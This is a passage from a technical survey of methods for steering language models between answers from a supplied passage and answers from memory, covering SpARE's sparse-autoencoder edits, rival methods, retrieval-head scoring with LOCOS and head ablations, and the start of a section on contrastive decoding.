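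z = σ(W(h − b) + b′)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a matrix of learned weights, b and b′ are learned offsets, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero (the Gemma version uses a higher threshold). A decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from the activations:

ĥ = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ + b

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i. For Llama3-8B, the dictionary has 131,072 features, or 32 for each number in the hidden state, but only a small fraction of them are active at any one token. Training brings ĥ as close as possible to h while holding most of the activations at zero. The features come without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one does.

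Public autoencoders already existed for Llama3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Zhao and colleagues trained their own for Llama2-7B on 10 billion tokens of text, which took about 300 hours per layer on an A100 graphics processor.

### From answers to features

SpARE starts with questions whose passages contradict the model's memory. The researchers run the model on these prompts and separate those where it gives the passage's answer from those where it gives the answer from its memory. For each prompt, they take the hidden state at the last token and pass it through the encoder.

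They then rank the features by mutual information, which measures how strongly a feature's activation depends on the source of the answer. For a feature Zᵢ and an answer Y, which comes from either the text or memory,

I(Zᵢ; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / (P(z) P(y))]

where the sum runs over the feature's possible activations z and the two sources y. Suppose that both sources are equally common. A feature that is active before every text answer and inactive before every memory answer has a mutual information of log 2, the highest possible value. A feature that behaves the same way before both has a mutual information of zero.

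The researchers keep the top features that together account for a set share of the total mutual information: 7% for Llama3-8B, 6% for Llama2-7B and 1% for Gemma-2-9B. Mutual information doesn't show which source a feature is linked to, so they classify a feature as a text feature if it is more active on average before text answers, and as a memory feature otherwise. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-9B, this gives 18 memory features and 42 text features.

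These averages also serve as targets. For a text feature, the target cᵢ is its average activation before text answers, and cᵢ is zero for every other feature. The memory targets mᵢ are defined the same way. The method needs about 128 examples, and using more helped only slightly.

### Editing the hidden state

To steer a model towards memory, SpARE computes how much of each text feature to remove and how much of each memory feature to add:

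z⁻ᵢ = min(zᵢ, cᵢ)

z⁺ᵢ = max(mᵢ − zᵢ, 0)

It never removes more of a feature than is present, and it adds only enough to reach the target. The new hidden state is

h′ = h − α Σ z⁻ᵢfᵢ + α Σ z⁺ᵢfᵢ

where α is the strength of the edit. Suppose that a text feature f₁ has an activation of 3 and a target of 2, and a memory feature f₂ has an activation of 0.5 and a target of 1.5. Then min(3, 2) is 2 and max(1.5 − 0.5, 0) is 1. With a strength of 1, the hidden state loses 2 units of the first direction and gains 1 unit of the second:

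h′ = h − 2f₁ + f₂

If the text feature's activation had been only 1.2, SpARE would have removed 1.2. If the memory feature's activation had already been 2, SpARE would have added nothing. Steering towards the text uses the same equations with the two sets of targets swapped.

SpARE adds and subtracts directions in the hidden state h instead of changing the activations in z and decoding them into a new hidden state. One of the two reasons Zhao and colleagues give for this is that the autoencoder's reconstruction, ĥ, is imperfect, so the model would lose whatever part of h is missing from ĥ. Adding and subtracting directions leaves that part in place. When they tried decoding the changed activations, accuracy fell almost to zero.

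The other reason is that a feature's activation can't be negative, which would limit the strength. The researchers used a strength of 2 for Llama3-8B. In the example, this would subtract 4 units of a feature whose activation was 3, which amounts to an activation of −1, and the encoder never produces negative values.

SpARE edits only the last token of the prompt, in layers 13 to 16 of Llama3-8B, layers 12 to 15 of Llama2-7B, and layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

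### Rival methods

The researchers compared SpARE with other ways of editing activations. TaskVec replaces the hidden state with the average hidden state from prompts where the model used the desired source. ActAdd adds that average to the hidden state and subtracts the average for the other source.

Another rival, spectral editing of activations (SEA), also has Edinburgh authors. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues introduced it in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) to reduce false and biased answers in general. They recorded a model's activations for truthful answers, for hallucinated answers and for its own default behaviour. The edit keeps the directions in the default activations that vary most closely with the truthful activations and those that vary least with the hallucinated ones. With the edit, Llama-2-7B-Chat rated the best answer most likely on 39.41%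 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, up from 36.96%, a gain of 20 questions. The gain was only 0.3 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for the 70-billion one. The edited 7-billion model took 21% longer to run than the unedited one. The paper's introduction gives the increase as 3.67%, but that figure is for a lighter version of the edit, which scored 38.31%. Reversing the edit lowered the score to 35.13%, which suggests that the directions carry some information about truthfulness.

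The comparison also included two decoding methods, DoLa and context-aware decoding, and a prompting method. For the prompting method, the researchers replaced the neutral solved examples in the prompt with ones that favour one source. Each example had a passage that contradicted the model's memory, followed by the answer from the desired source.

### Results on NQ-Swap and Macnoise

The table gives exact-match rates on NQ-Swap. The memory columns show how often a model gave the remembered answer when steered towards memory, and the text columns show how often it gave the passage's answer when steered towards the text.

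| Method | Memory, Llama3-8B | Memory, Llama2-7B | Memory, Gemma-2-9B | Text, Llama3-8B | Text, Llama2-7B | Text, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.63% | 22.23% | 26.32% | 42.69% | 41.67% | 45.96% |
| TaskVec | 24.16% | 24.88% | 29.85% | 41.88% | 38.25% | 45.52% |
| ActAdd | 37.87% | 31.43% | 27.67% | 51.91% | 47.48% | 46.90% |
| SEA, linear | 21.03% | 23.73% | 24.43% | 43.61% | 47.73% | 52.95% |
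| SEA, non-linear | 13.64% | 16.66% | 23.79% | 57.08% | 48.04% | 61.45% |
| DoLa | 25.53% | 16.50% | 20.58% | 44.29% | 33.54% | 15.90% |
| Context-aware decoding | 33.72% | 31.23% | 41.17% | 65.65% | 54.69% | 63.10% |
| In-context examples | 43.73% | 31.67% | 43.10% | 73.35% | 63.33% | 70.19% |
| SpARE | 47.51% | 43.76% | 44.11% | 77.69% | 69.32% | 73.78% |

SpARE had the highest rate in every column. For Llama3-8B, it raised the rate of memory answers from 26.63% to 47.51% and text answers from 42.69% to 77.69%. In-context examples came closest, at 43.73% and 73.35%. For Gemma-2-9B, SpARE beat in-context examples by only one percentage point in memory answers, which is less than the variation between different sets of examples.

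SpARE also came first in all six comparisons on Macnoise, where it produced text answers 87% to 92% of the time. In-context examples reduced text answers to about 50%, below the unsteered rates of 59% to 69%. TaskVec, which barely changed anything on NQ-Swap, reached 88.47% for Llama3-8B and 86.91% for Llama2-7B on Macnoise. SpARE's lead over any one rival therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

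SpARE was less effective at steering models towards memory than towards the text. On NQ-Swap, it raised text answers by 28 to 35 points and memory answers by 18 to 22. On Macnoise, it raised memory answers by as little as 12 points, and no model gave the remembered answer even half the time. All the methods compared had more trouble in this direction, which the researchers attribute to the models' general preference for the text. This is a serious weakness, because misinformation in the prompt is the main reason to steer a model towards memory.

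### Ablations and layers

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which mattered. In one version, they subtracted and added the full target values for every prompt, regardless of the features' current activations, and the results were close to those without steering. Adding the desired features without removing the unwanted ones made the model perform worse than it did without steering. When they only removed the unwanted features, accuracy was zero in both directions.

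They read the zero as a sign that the removal erases the original behaviour. But subtracting features at double strength might also damage the hidden state so badly that the model can't answer anything. Removing the same amount of unrelated features would help tell these explanations apart.

They also edited one layer at a time. The middle layers gave the most control in Llama3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the conflict probe was also most accurate there. A later result from Fouilhé and colleagues suggests why editing the middle layers works well. They applied each model's final output step to the hidden state at every layer to see which answer it favoured. In all the model families they tested, the remembered answer and the false one separated clearly only in the second half of the network. They did not test Llama3-8B, but if it behaves the same way, edits at layers 13 to 16 of its 32 layers come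 just before the two answers separate.

### Effects on the conflict probe

The researchers then edited Llama3-8B's hidden states at layer 15 and applied their conflict probe to the edited model. Steering towards memory immediately made the probe worse at recognising conflicts, because the hidden states became more like those from prompts where the passage agreed with the model's memory, while steering towards the text made the probe better. Steering towards the text also made the hidden states more concentrated from layer 19 onwards, and steering towards memory made them less concentrated. Without steering, hidden states are also more concentrated when the model answers from the text than when it answers from memory.

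This could mean that the conflict signal drives the choice of source, or that the probe partly learned to detect when the model is about to give a remembered answer. In the probe's training data, the model normally gives the remembered answer when a passage agrees with its memory, and usually gives a different one when the passage conflicts with it. If the probe learned this pattern, steering towards memory would lower its score even if the conflict signal had no influence on the choice of source.

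A system that combined the two tools would need to run the probe on a layer before the edit. Otherwise, steering towards memory could hide the conflict the probe is supposed to detect.

### Simpler vectors and fewer features

Two later papers tested SpARE independently, though only for steering models towards the text. Both propose improvements on it, so their authors had more reason to tune their own methods than to tune SpARE.

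*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared SpARE's choice of features with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which needs no autoencoder. CAA extends the original ActAdd method, which subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another, by averaging such differences over many pairs of prompts (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026).

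On NQ-Swap, the share of Llama2-7B's answers that came from the text rose from 38.14% to 69.71% with SpARE's features and to 63.61% with CAA. For Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 41.07% to 59.79% with SpARE and to 60.34% with CAA. CAA, which uses a simple average, achieved about four fifths of SpARE's gain in Llama2-7B and slightly more than SpARE's gain in Gemma-2-2B.

In the original tests, Zhao and colleagues built their version of ActAdd from averages over many prompts, which makes it very similar to CAA, but it raised Llama2-7B's text answers by only six points, compared with 25 in the later test. Tuning may explain much of the difference, because they tried ActAdd at different layers but describe searching over strengths only for SpARE and the decoding methods.

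The later results also cast doubt on the ablation in which a fixed edit failed. Liu and colleagues added the same vector to every prompt at a single layer, without adjusting it for the features' current activations, and still matched the 69.32% that Zhao and colleagues achieved by editing four layers of Llama2-7B. A fixed edit can therefore work, and the one in the ablation may have failed because its strength suited only the full method.

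Mutual information doesn't seem to be essential either. Choosing the features whose average activations differed most gave 68.49% for Llama2-7B. For the larger Gemma-3-12B, this simpler rule gave 63.03%, slightly better than the 61.33% from mutual information. In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced half of the selected features with random ones from further down the ranking, and some of these mixtures beat the original selection.

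*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that many of SpARE's features are unnecessary. In two layers of Gemma-2-9B, some single features changed more answers than the whole set did. The paper's method instead uses features that many other features help to activate, and it needed only eight of them in Gemma-2-9B.

They tested both methods on prompts where the model had ignored the altered passage. For Gemma-2-9B, SpARE switched 69.50% of answers to the passage's answer on NQ-Swap and 43.00% on Macnoise, compared with 79.33% and 75.83% for the new method. Across three models and both datasets, the new method led by an average of ten percentage points, but more than half of that lead came from Gemma-2-9B on Macnoise.

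Zhang and colleagues also found that strengthening an important feature at the last token made most attention heads in a later layer attend more to the answer's tokens in the passage. Steering towards the text therefore seems to work at least partly by making later layers read the answer from the passage.

### Damage to answers that were already right

A steering method should leave an answer alone if it already comes from the desired source. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, SpARE preserved such answers about as well as in-context examples did. Context-aware decoding was best at preserving answers that came from the text, but it failed to preserve many that came from the model's memory.

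Zhang and colleagues also tested SpARE on prompts without any conflict, which the models had almost always answered correctly without steering, and it made them less accurate. On NQ-Swap, steering towards the text lowered accuracy from 99.83% to 88.17% for Llama-3-8B, from 99.00% to 84.50% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 100% to 76.83% for Gemma-2-9B.

This matters for any system that steers every prompt, because most retrieved passages agree with the model. Suppose that the model wrongly ignores the passage in a share p of prompts and answers the rest correctly. If steering corrects a share g of the wrong answers and spoils a share l of the right ones, it improves overall accuracy only if

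p > l / (g + l)

For Gemma-2-9B, g is about 0.69 and l about 0.23, so SpARE helps only if the model ignores the passage in more than 25% of prompts. For Llama-3-8B the threshold is about 15%. Zhang and colleagues' method does far less damage, and its thresholds are about 1% and 6%. Applying SpARE only to prompts that a conflict probe flags would also reduce the damage, if the probe raises few false alarms.

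### Comparison with prompting

The *AxBench* benchmark (2025) raised broader doubts about sparse autoencoders. It tests whether a steering method can make a model include a given concept, such as baseball, in its response to an instruction. Even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than editing activations.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly defend autoencoders. They used tagged posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites to work out which features correspond to which concepts. Steering with these features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but worse than prompting. They add that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

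*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) also attributes the earlier weak results to poor feature selection. Some features mainly respond to the input and others mainly affect the output, and steering works when researchers choose those that affect the output. SpARE partly does this by ranking features according to the answer that follows, but a feature can correlate with the answer without influencing it. In November 2026, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* still concluded that autoencoder steering had shown no clear advantage in comparable settings.

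How much SpARE improves on prompting in knowledge conflicts depends on the model. SpARE did better than in-context examples in all 12 original comparisons. On prompts where Llama-3-8B had ignored the NQ-Swap passage, Zhang and colleagues found that SpARE switched 68.83% of the answers, compared with 22.83% for in-context examples. But in Jeripity Venkata's tests, which used simple conflicts, GPT-5.5 nearly always used the source that the prompt named, so SpARE would have little to improve on conflicts that simple.

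### Attention heads with changing roles

Other researchers have tried to control which source a model uses through its attention heads. Earlier work divided the influential heads into context heads, which promote the answer in the text, and memory heads, which promote the remembered answer. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the same head can promote either answer, depending on the prompt.

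They disabled heads one at a time in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, while it answered questions about capital cities. The prompt contained either a bare false statement or a coherent passage supporting the false answer. Disabling one of the heads raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 with the bare statement but lowered it by 0.17 with the passage. The effect reversed in this way for two of the four heads that had the largest effects with the bare statement.

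The effects of disabling several heads were not additive. With the coherent passage, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Disabling the most helpful head raised it to 0.12 and disabling the top three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues think this is because each head works on the output of earlier layers, so disabling one head can change what later heads do.

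Their own method, JuICE (short for "just run twice"), uses only attention heads whose effect has the same direction in every kind of conflict. It runs the model once and saves these heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of them. On capital cities, Gemma-2b gave the remembered answer 15.1% of the time after a bare false statement and 1.1% after a coherent passage. JuICE raised these rates to 95.1% and 93.0%.

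That is much stronger control towards memory than SpARE achieved, but the questions were easier. Gemma-2b answered 94.1% of them correctly when nothing in the prompt contradicted it. It answered only 47.0% of questions about company founders correctly without a conflict, and on these JuICE reached 39.5% after a bare statement and 43.2% after a passage. Steering can't recover a fact the model never learned, which may also have limited SpARE if some of its test questions were too hard for the models.

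JuICE was less impressive at getting models to answer from the text. On NQ-Swap, it raised the rate of such answers from 24.5% to 49.5% for Llama2-7B and from 18.5% to 35.3% for Llama3-8B. Context-aware decoding reached 34.7% for Llama3-8B. The unsteered rates are far below those in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

Similar reversals might occur with SpARE, because the effect of an autoencoder feature also depends on what later layers do with it. A feature that promotes the text in one kind of conflict might not do so in another.

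### Practical limits

NQ-Swap and Macnoise both call for short answers, often a single name. SpARE edits the state that produces the first token, which largely determines a short answer such as "Taiwan". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for long answers or questions that require several steps of reasoning. Liu and colleagues used SpARE's selection rule on a task with longer outputs, making the continuation of a film review more positive. For Llama2-7B, the success rate was 65.63%, compared with 44.95% for CAA, but for Gemma-2-2B the difference was only two points. This task also tested control of tone rather than whether a model can keep to one source over several paragraphs.

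SpARE also needs a trained autoencoder for every layer it edits. At 300 hours per layer, training them for the four layers it edits in Llama2-7B would take about 1,200 hours of processor time. Zhang and colleagues found no suitable autoencoders for models with 70 billion parameters or more. CAA and JuICE don't need autoencoders, but they do need access to the model's activations, as SpARE does, and providers of commercial models don't normally give customers that access.

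A more basic limit is that someone has to decide in advance which source the model should use. A conflict probe can detect a disagreement, but not whether the passage is a correction or a falsehood. Zhao and colleagues suggest that another model could act as a critic, but the critic would then have to judge which source is right. Choosing the wrong source can lead to more false answers. When the researchers steered Llama3-8B towards the text on NQ-Swap, it repeated the passage's false answers nearly twice as often.

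## Disabling attention heads to find those that read the context

SpARE edits the residual stream after all the attention heads in a layer have added to it. Other researchers look for the heads that carry information from the text to the answer, then disable them to see what the model loses. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) introduced LOCOS, which selects heads by both what they add to the answer and which words they attend to.

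### Where a head reads and what it writes

An attention head works in two steps. It first gives a weight to every position up to the current one. To do this, it compares a query vector q from the current position with a key vector k_j from each position j:

α_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the two vectors. The weights add up to 1. The head then takes a value vector v_j from each position, multiplies it by an output matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The amount that comes from position j is

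o_j = α_j W v_j

The queries and keys determine where a head reads, and the values and output matrix determine what it writes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these operations are separable, so two heads can have identical attention weights and still add different information.

### Copying a hidden sentence

Wu, Wang and colleagues, including Yao Fu at Edinburgh, named retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024). They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks a question about it. One needle describes eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco.

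By their rule, a head copies a token if the position it attends to most lies in the needle and holds the same token that the model writes next. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set that the head copies, then

retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests on texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of the heads in each model were retrieval heads.

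Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100, while disabling random heads lowered scores much less. One model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich. With fewer heads disabled, it mentioned the sandwich but left out Dolores Park. Disabling the heads hardly affected Mistral-7B-Instruct when it answered knowledge and maths questions directly, but made it do much worse when it reasoned step by step, probably because it then had to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

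The copying rule counts a head only when it writes the same word it attends to, so a head that attends to "Paris" and writes "France" would score zero, however useful it was. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measured how much attention passes from the question to the relevant text. Their score doesn't require exact copying, but it still doesn't measure what the head writes.

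### Needles that share no words with the question

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, made the needle test harder by removing nearly all the words shared by the question and the needle. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, so the test requires it to use some parametric knowledge as well as the text.

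Eleven of the 13 models that Modarressi and colleagues tested scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as on short texts. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Those models are now old, but small open models still lose accuracy on long texts. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's accuracy falls from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000.

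Under the copying rule, the top head's average score is 0.97 on the ordinary needle test but only 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the token a head attends to and the token the model writes. The two can still match, however, because the answer, "Yuki", is in the needle and a head could copy it. The scoring may also contribute, because Wu and colleagues' formula divides by the length of the needle. A head that copies a one-token name from a 12-token needle can therefore score at most 1/12, or about 0.08. Gema and colleagues state the rule without this division, so it is unclear whether the division affected their figure.

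A head can also attend to "Opera House" and write "Yuki". Earlier heads may have copied information about who lives there to that position, and the head's output matrix can turn that information into the name.

### The LOCOS score

Each token y in the vocabulary has its own vector, u_y. Apart from a rescaling step, the token's logit is the product of this vector with the final state of the residual stream. LOCOS therefore measures how far a head's output from position j points towards the correct token:

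φ_j = u_y · o_j = α_j (u_y · W v_j)

Gema and colleagues illustrate the formula with hypothetical numbers for two heads that read "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". The first attends to it with a weight of 0.30, but its output is at right angles to the vector for "Yuki", so it contributes about zero. The second attends with a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3. A method based on attention would select the first head, whereas LOCOS selects the second.

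A head might also push towards "Yuki" from every position, whatever the text says. To exclude such heads, LOCOS compares the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has n tokens and the whole text has N, then

Φ⁺ = sum of φ_j over the needle

Φ⁻ = n / (N − n) × sum of φ_j over all other positions

The fraction scales the contribution of the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. For example, if a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 to the logit and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, the scaled contribution of those other tokens is 12/2,988 × 58.3, or 0.23, and the difference is about 4.5. A head that contributed equally from every position would get a difference of zero.

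The final score is the average difference over every step at which the model wrote a correct answer token:

S = (1/M) Σ (Φ⁺ − Φ⁻)

where M is the number of such steps across all the trials. LOCOS uses only trials in which the output contained more than half of the right answer's words. A negative score means that the head contributed more to the answer from elsewhere in the text than from the needle, or that it pushed against the answer when it read the needle.

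The score measures only a head's direct effect on the logit. Later layers can amplify or cancel what a head writes, and feed-forward blocks can transform it, so LOCOS will miss a head whose output points towards the answer only after such a transformation.

### Ablations on six models

Gema and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models (8B, 14B and 32B), two Gemma-3 models (12B and 27B) and OLMo-3.1-32B. They disabled a head by replacing its queries with an average query, which makes it spread its attention about evenly whatever the text contains. They then ran each model on 800 NoLiMa trials not used to select heads. The score is the share of the right answer's words that appear, in order, in the output. With no heads disabled, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on texts of only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

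| How the heads were selected | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying rule on the ordinary needle test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying rule on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads, about 4% of Qwen3-8B's total, reduced the model's score to almost zero, while disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads also reduced the score to almost zero in four of the other five models, and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

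Unlike the copying rule, LOCOS measures what a head writes and compares the needle with the rest of the text. To separate the effects of these differences, Gema and colleagues tested a version that kept the comparison but used only the attention weights. Disabling 50 heads chosen by this version reduced Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148. In this model, about half of LOCOS's advantage over the best copying rule therefore comes from measuring what heads write, and the other half comes from the comparison and from dropping the requirement of an exact copy. The attention-only version left Qwen3-32B with a score of 0.346, but it was about as effective as LOCOS for Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

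Gemma-3-27B is the exception. Disabling the 20 heads chosen by the attention-only version reduced its score to 0.118, while disabling the 20 chosen by LOCOS reduced it only to 0.369. The researchers suspected that later layers were changing the heads' output, so they added a learned correction for this. The corrected version closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads, but it chose worse heads than plain LOCOS when they disabled few. The exception remains unexplained, and attention alone seems to be the better way to choose heads in this model.

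Disabling the 50 LOCOS heads also lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on other tasks. On MuSiQue, where questions require facts from several paragraphs, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08. On BABILong, where the model might read a story about people moving a football and have to say where the football is, accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.20.

The effect was less consistent in the other models. Across six models and two tasks, disabling the LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of the 12 comparisons. On MuSiQue, disabling the heads chosen by the copying rule did more damage in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, perhaps because the task involves both copying and inference. Disabling the LOCOS heads also hurt performance on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa. LOCOS therefore finds heads that help with reading in general, including some that the copying rule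 misses.

### Is the ablation circular?

LOCOS selects heads that contribute to the right answer, so disabling them might lower the NoLiMa score even if they don't read the needle. To test this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 lowest-ranked heads, which all have negative LOCOS scores. They describe these heads as contributing strongly to the answer, but from other parts of the text. The NoLiMa score stayed close to normal, so removing strong contributions to the answer is not enough on its own to cause the collapse.

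This control has a weakness, because a head that makes the answer less likely when it reads the needle also gets a negative score. Disabling such a head should help the model, which could hide the damage from disabling others. The results on MuSiQue and BABILong answer the objection better. LOCOS selected the heads for their contribution to characters' names in NoLiMa, but disabling them also made Qwen3-8B worse at finding other kinds of answers in different texts.

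### Heads that change from word to word

All these methods produce a fixed list of heads for each model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying rule separately to each token a model generated. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied from the needle at a typical step, but 238 of its 1,024 heads did so at least once. In Qwen3-8B, about 20 heads copied at a typical step, and 415 of 1,152 did so at least once. Wu and colleagues had already noticed some of this variation in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, where 12 heads were active in every test while weaker ones responded only to certain words.

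Lin and colleagues' figures suggest that a long fixed list includes most of the active heads, although they conclude that it misses most of them. They measured overlap by dividing the number of heads in both the list and the active set by the number in either. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap was 0.35 with the top 20 heads and 0.12 with the top 100. But only about 13 heads are active at a typical step, so the overlap with a list of 100 can't exceed 13/100, or 0.13, even if the list includes all of them. The measured value is about 95% of that maximum, so the top 100 must include nearly all the active heads. By the same reasoning, the top 20 include roughly two thirds.

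At each step, they also ran the model once to find which heads were copying the next token, then disabled those heads and ran the step again. This did far more damage than disabling the same number of heads from a fixed list. That is unsurprising, because they chose the heads using the token the model was about to write.

Their practical test avoids this problem by predicting the active heads from the model's hidden state. On HotpotQA, which requires facts from several passages, they used the predicted heads to choose which parts of the text the model could see. Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score of 0.559 with the predicted heads and 0.510 with a fixed set. Llama-3.2-3B did better with the fixed set (0.539 to 0.499), and the other three models gained less than 0.02 from using predicted heads. A fixed list is therefore a reasonable approximation, at least for short answers like those in NoLiMa.

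Models also differ in how widely they spread retrieval across heads. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained models to prefer their normal responses over those they gave with retrieval heads disabled. On a set of long-text tasks at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 46.40 to 48.68. Qwen3-8B, where retrieval is less concentrated in a few heads, gained only 0.89 points, slightly less than when the researchers disabled random heads instead. Researchers can also disable retrieval heads during decoding to compare a model's normal predictions with its impaired ones.

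### Separate routes for reading and recall

If a model uses certain heads to read the text but not to recall facts, disabling those heads should leave its recall intact. Gema and colleagues tested this with questions about which country a city belongs to, 100 questions about popular subjects from PopQA, and simple addition and subtraction. Disabling the LOCOS heads left accuracy on these tasks close to normal. The city questions are a particularly useful control because NoLiMa relies on similar knowledge. If a model can still name Dresden's country but can't find Yuki, it has probably lost the ability to use the needle rather than the stored fact about Dresden.

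They summarise the contrast in a dissociation score. If R is the NoLiMa score and P is the average accuracy on the three control tasks, then for k disabled heads

DS(k) = (R₀ − R(k)) / R₀ − (P₀ − P(k)) / P₀

where R₀ and P₀ are the values with no heads disabled. Suppose that the NoLiMa score falls from 0.40 to 0.10, a loss of 75%, and accuracy on the controls falls from 0.80 to 0.76, a loss of 5%. The dissociation score is then 0.70. A score of 1 means that the model can no longer retrieve anything but recalls facts as well as before.

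LOCOS reached the highest peak dissociation score in all six models. Its heads may not be more specialised than those chosen by the copying rule, though, because a method also scores low if disabling its heads does little damage of any kind. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads chosen by the copying rule lowered the NoLiMa score by only 27%, so their dissociation score at that point could not exceed 0.27 unless performance on the controls improved.

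Other experiments found a less clean separation. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, traced answers back through each model to the heads that produced them. They compared the heads behind substitute answers in NQ-Swap with those behind correct answers given without a passage, and selected 100 context heads and 100 memory heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the memory heads mostly harmed answers given without a passage, as expected, but disabling the context heads harmed those answers too. The researchers think this is because context heads help to process the question, the same difficulty the *DeCoRe* paper raised about disabling heads.

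LOCOS may avoid this problem in some models because it tends to select heads in late layers. In Qwen3-8B, its top heads are in layers 29 to 34 of 36. Kahardipraja and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers process the instructions and heads in later layers retrieve the answer. Gema and colleagues also seem to have asked their control questions without a long text around them. The LOCOS heads may therefore help a model handle long prompts of any kind, including those it could answer from memory.

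*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) ranked heads by how well they convey a task to the model, once for tasks that use the text and once for tasks that use memory. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top 2% of heads for the two kinds of task didn't overlap, but each group had only six or seven heads. The top 10% overlapped by 21%, and by 16% in Llama-3.2-1B. Two unrelated selections would overlap by about 10%, so these small models don't seem to keep the two functions in separate heads.

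Even if reading and recall use separate routes, that doesn't determine which prevails when they disagree, and none of the LOCOS experiments tests this. NoLiMa's needles are about invented characters, which the model has no stored facts about, and the control questions have no passage to contradict the model's memory. In a real conflict, both routes add to the same residual stream. Jeripity Venkata cites research that attributes failures in such conflicts partly to heads that fail to track the text and partly to feed-forward blocks that overwrite it with remembered facts. LOCOS scores only heads, and the JuICE experiments showed that a head can promote the text in one conflict and memory in another.

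Kahardipraja and colleagues' results on NQ-Swap come closest to a direct test. When they disabled memory heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the model gave the passage's false answer slightly more often, which suggests that the two routes compete. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a version of NoLiMa that could extend this test by adding a second needle that contradicts common knowledge, such as one that places the Semper Opera House in another city. Disabling the LOCOS heads on such prompts would show whether a model that can no longer read the text answers from what it learned in training or fails to answer.

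## Decoding methods that favour the supplied text

A model with its retrieval heads disabled is worse at using its prompt, but comparing it with the intact model can show which words depend on the text. Contrastive decoding makes a comparison of this kind at every step and favours the tokens that lose probability in the impaired version. It changes only how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities, so it leaves the weights alone and usually needs no training. The original version, from 2022, compared a large model with a small one. Most later versions run one model in two ways, and many of them fit a single formula:

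p′(y) ∝ p(y) × [p(y) / p₋(y)]^α

Here p(y) is the normal model's probability for token y, p₋(y) is the impaired version's, and α sets the strength of the contrast. The program then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A token equally probable in both versions has a ratio of 1 and gets no boost, and an α of zero gives ordinary decoding. The methods differ mainly in what the impaired version lacks.

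### Removing the passage

In context-aware decoding (CAD), the impaired version lacks the passage. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, ran a model with a passage c and a question x, ran it again with the question alone, and combined the logits:

(1 + α) logit(y | c, x) − α logit(y | x)

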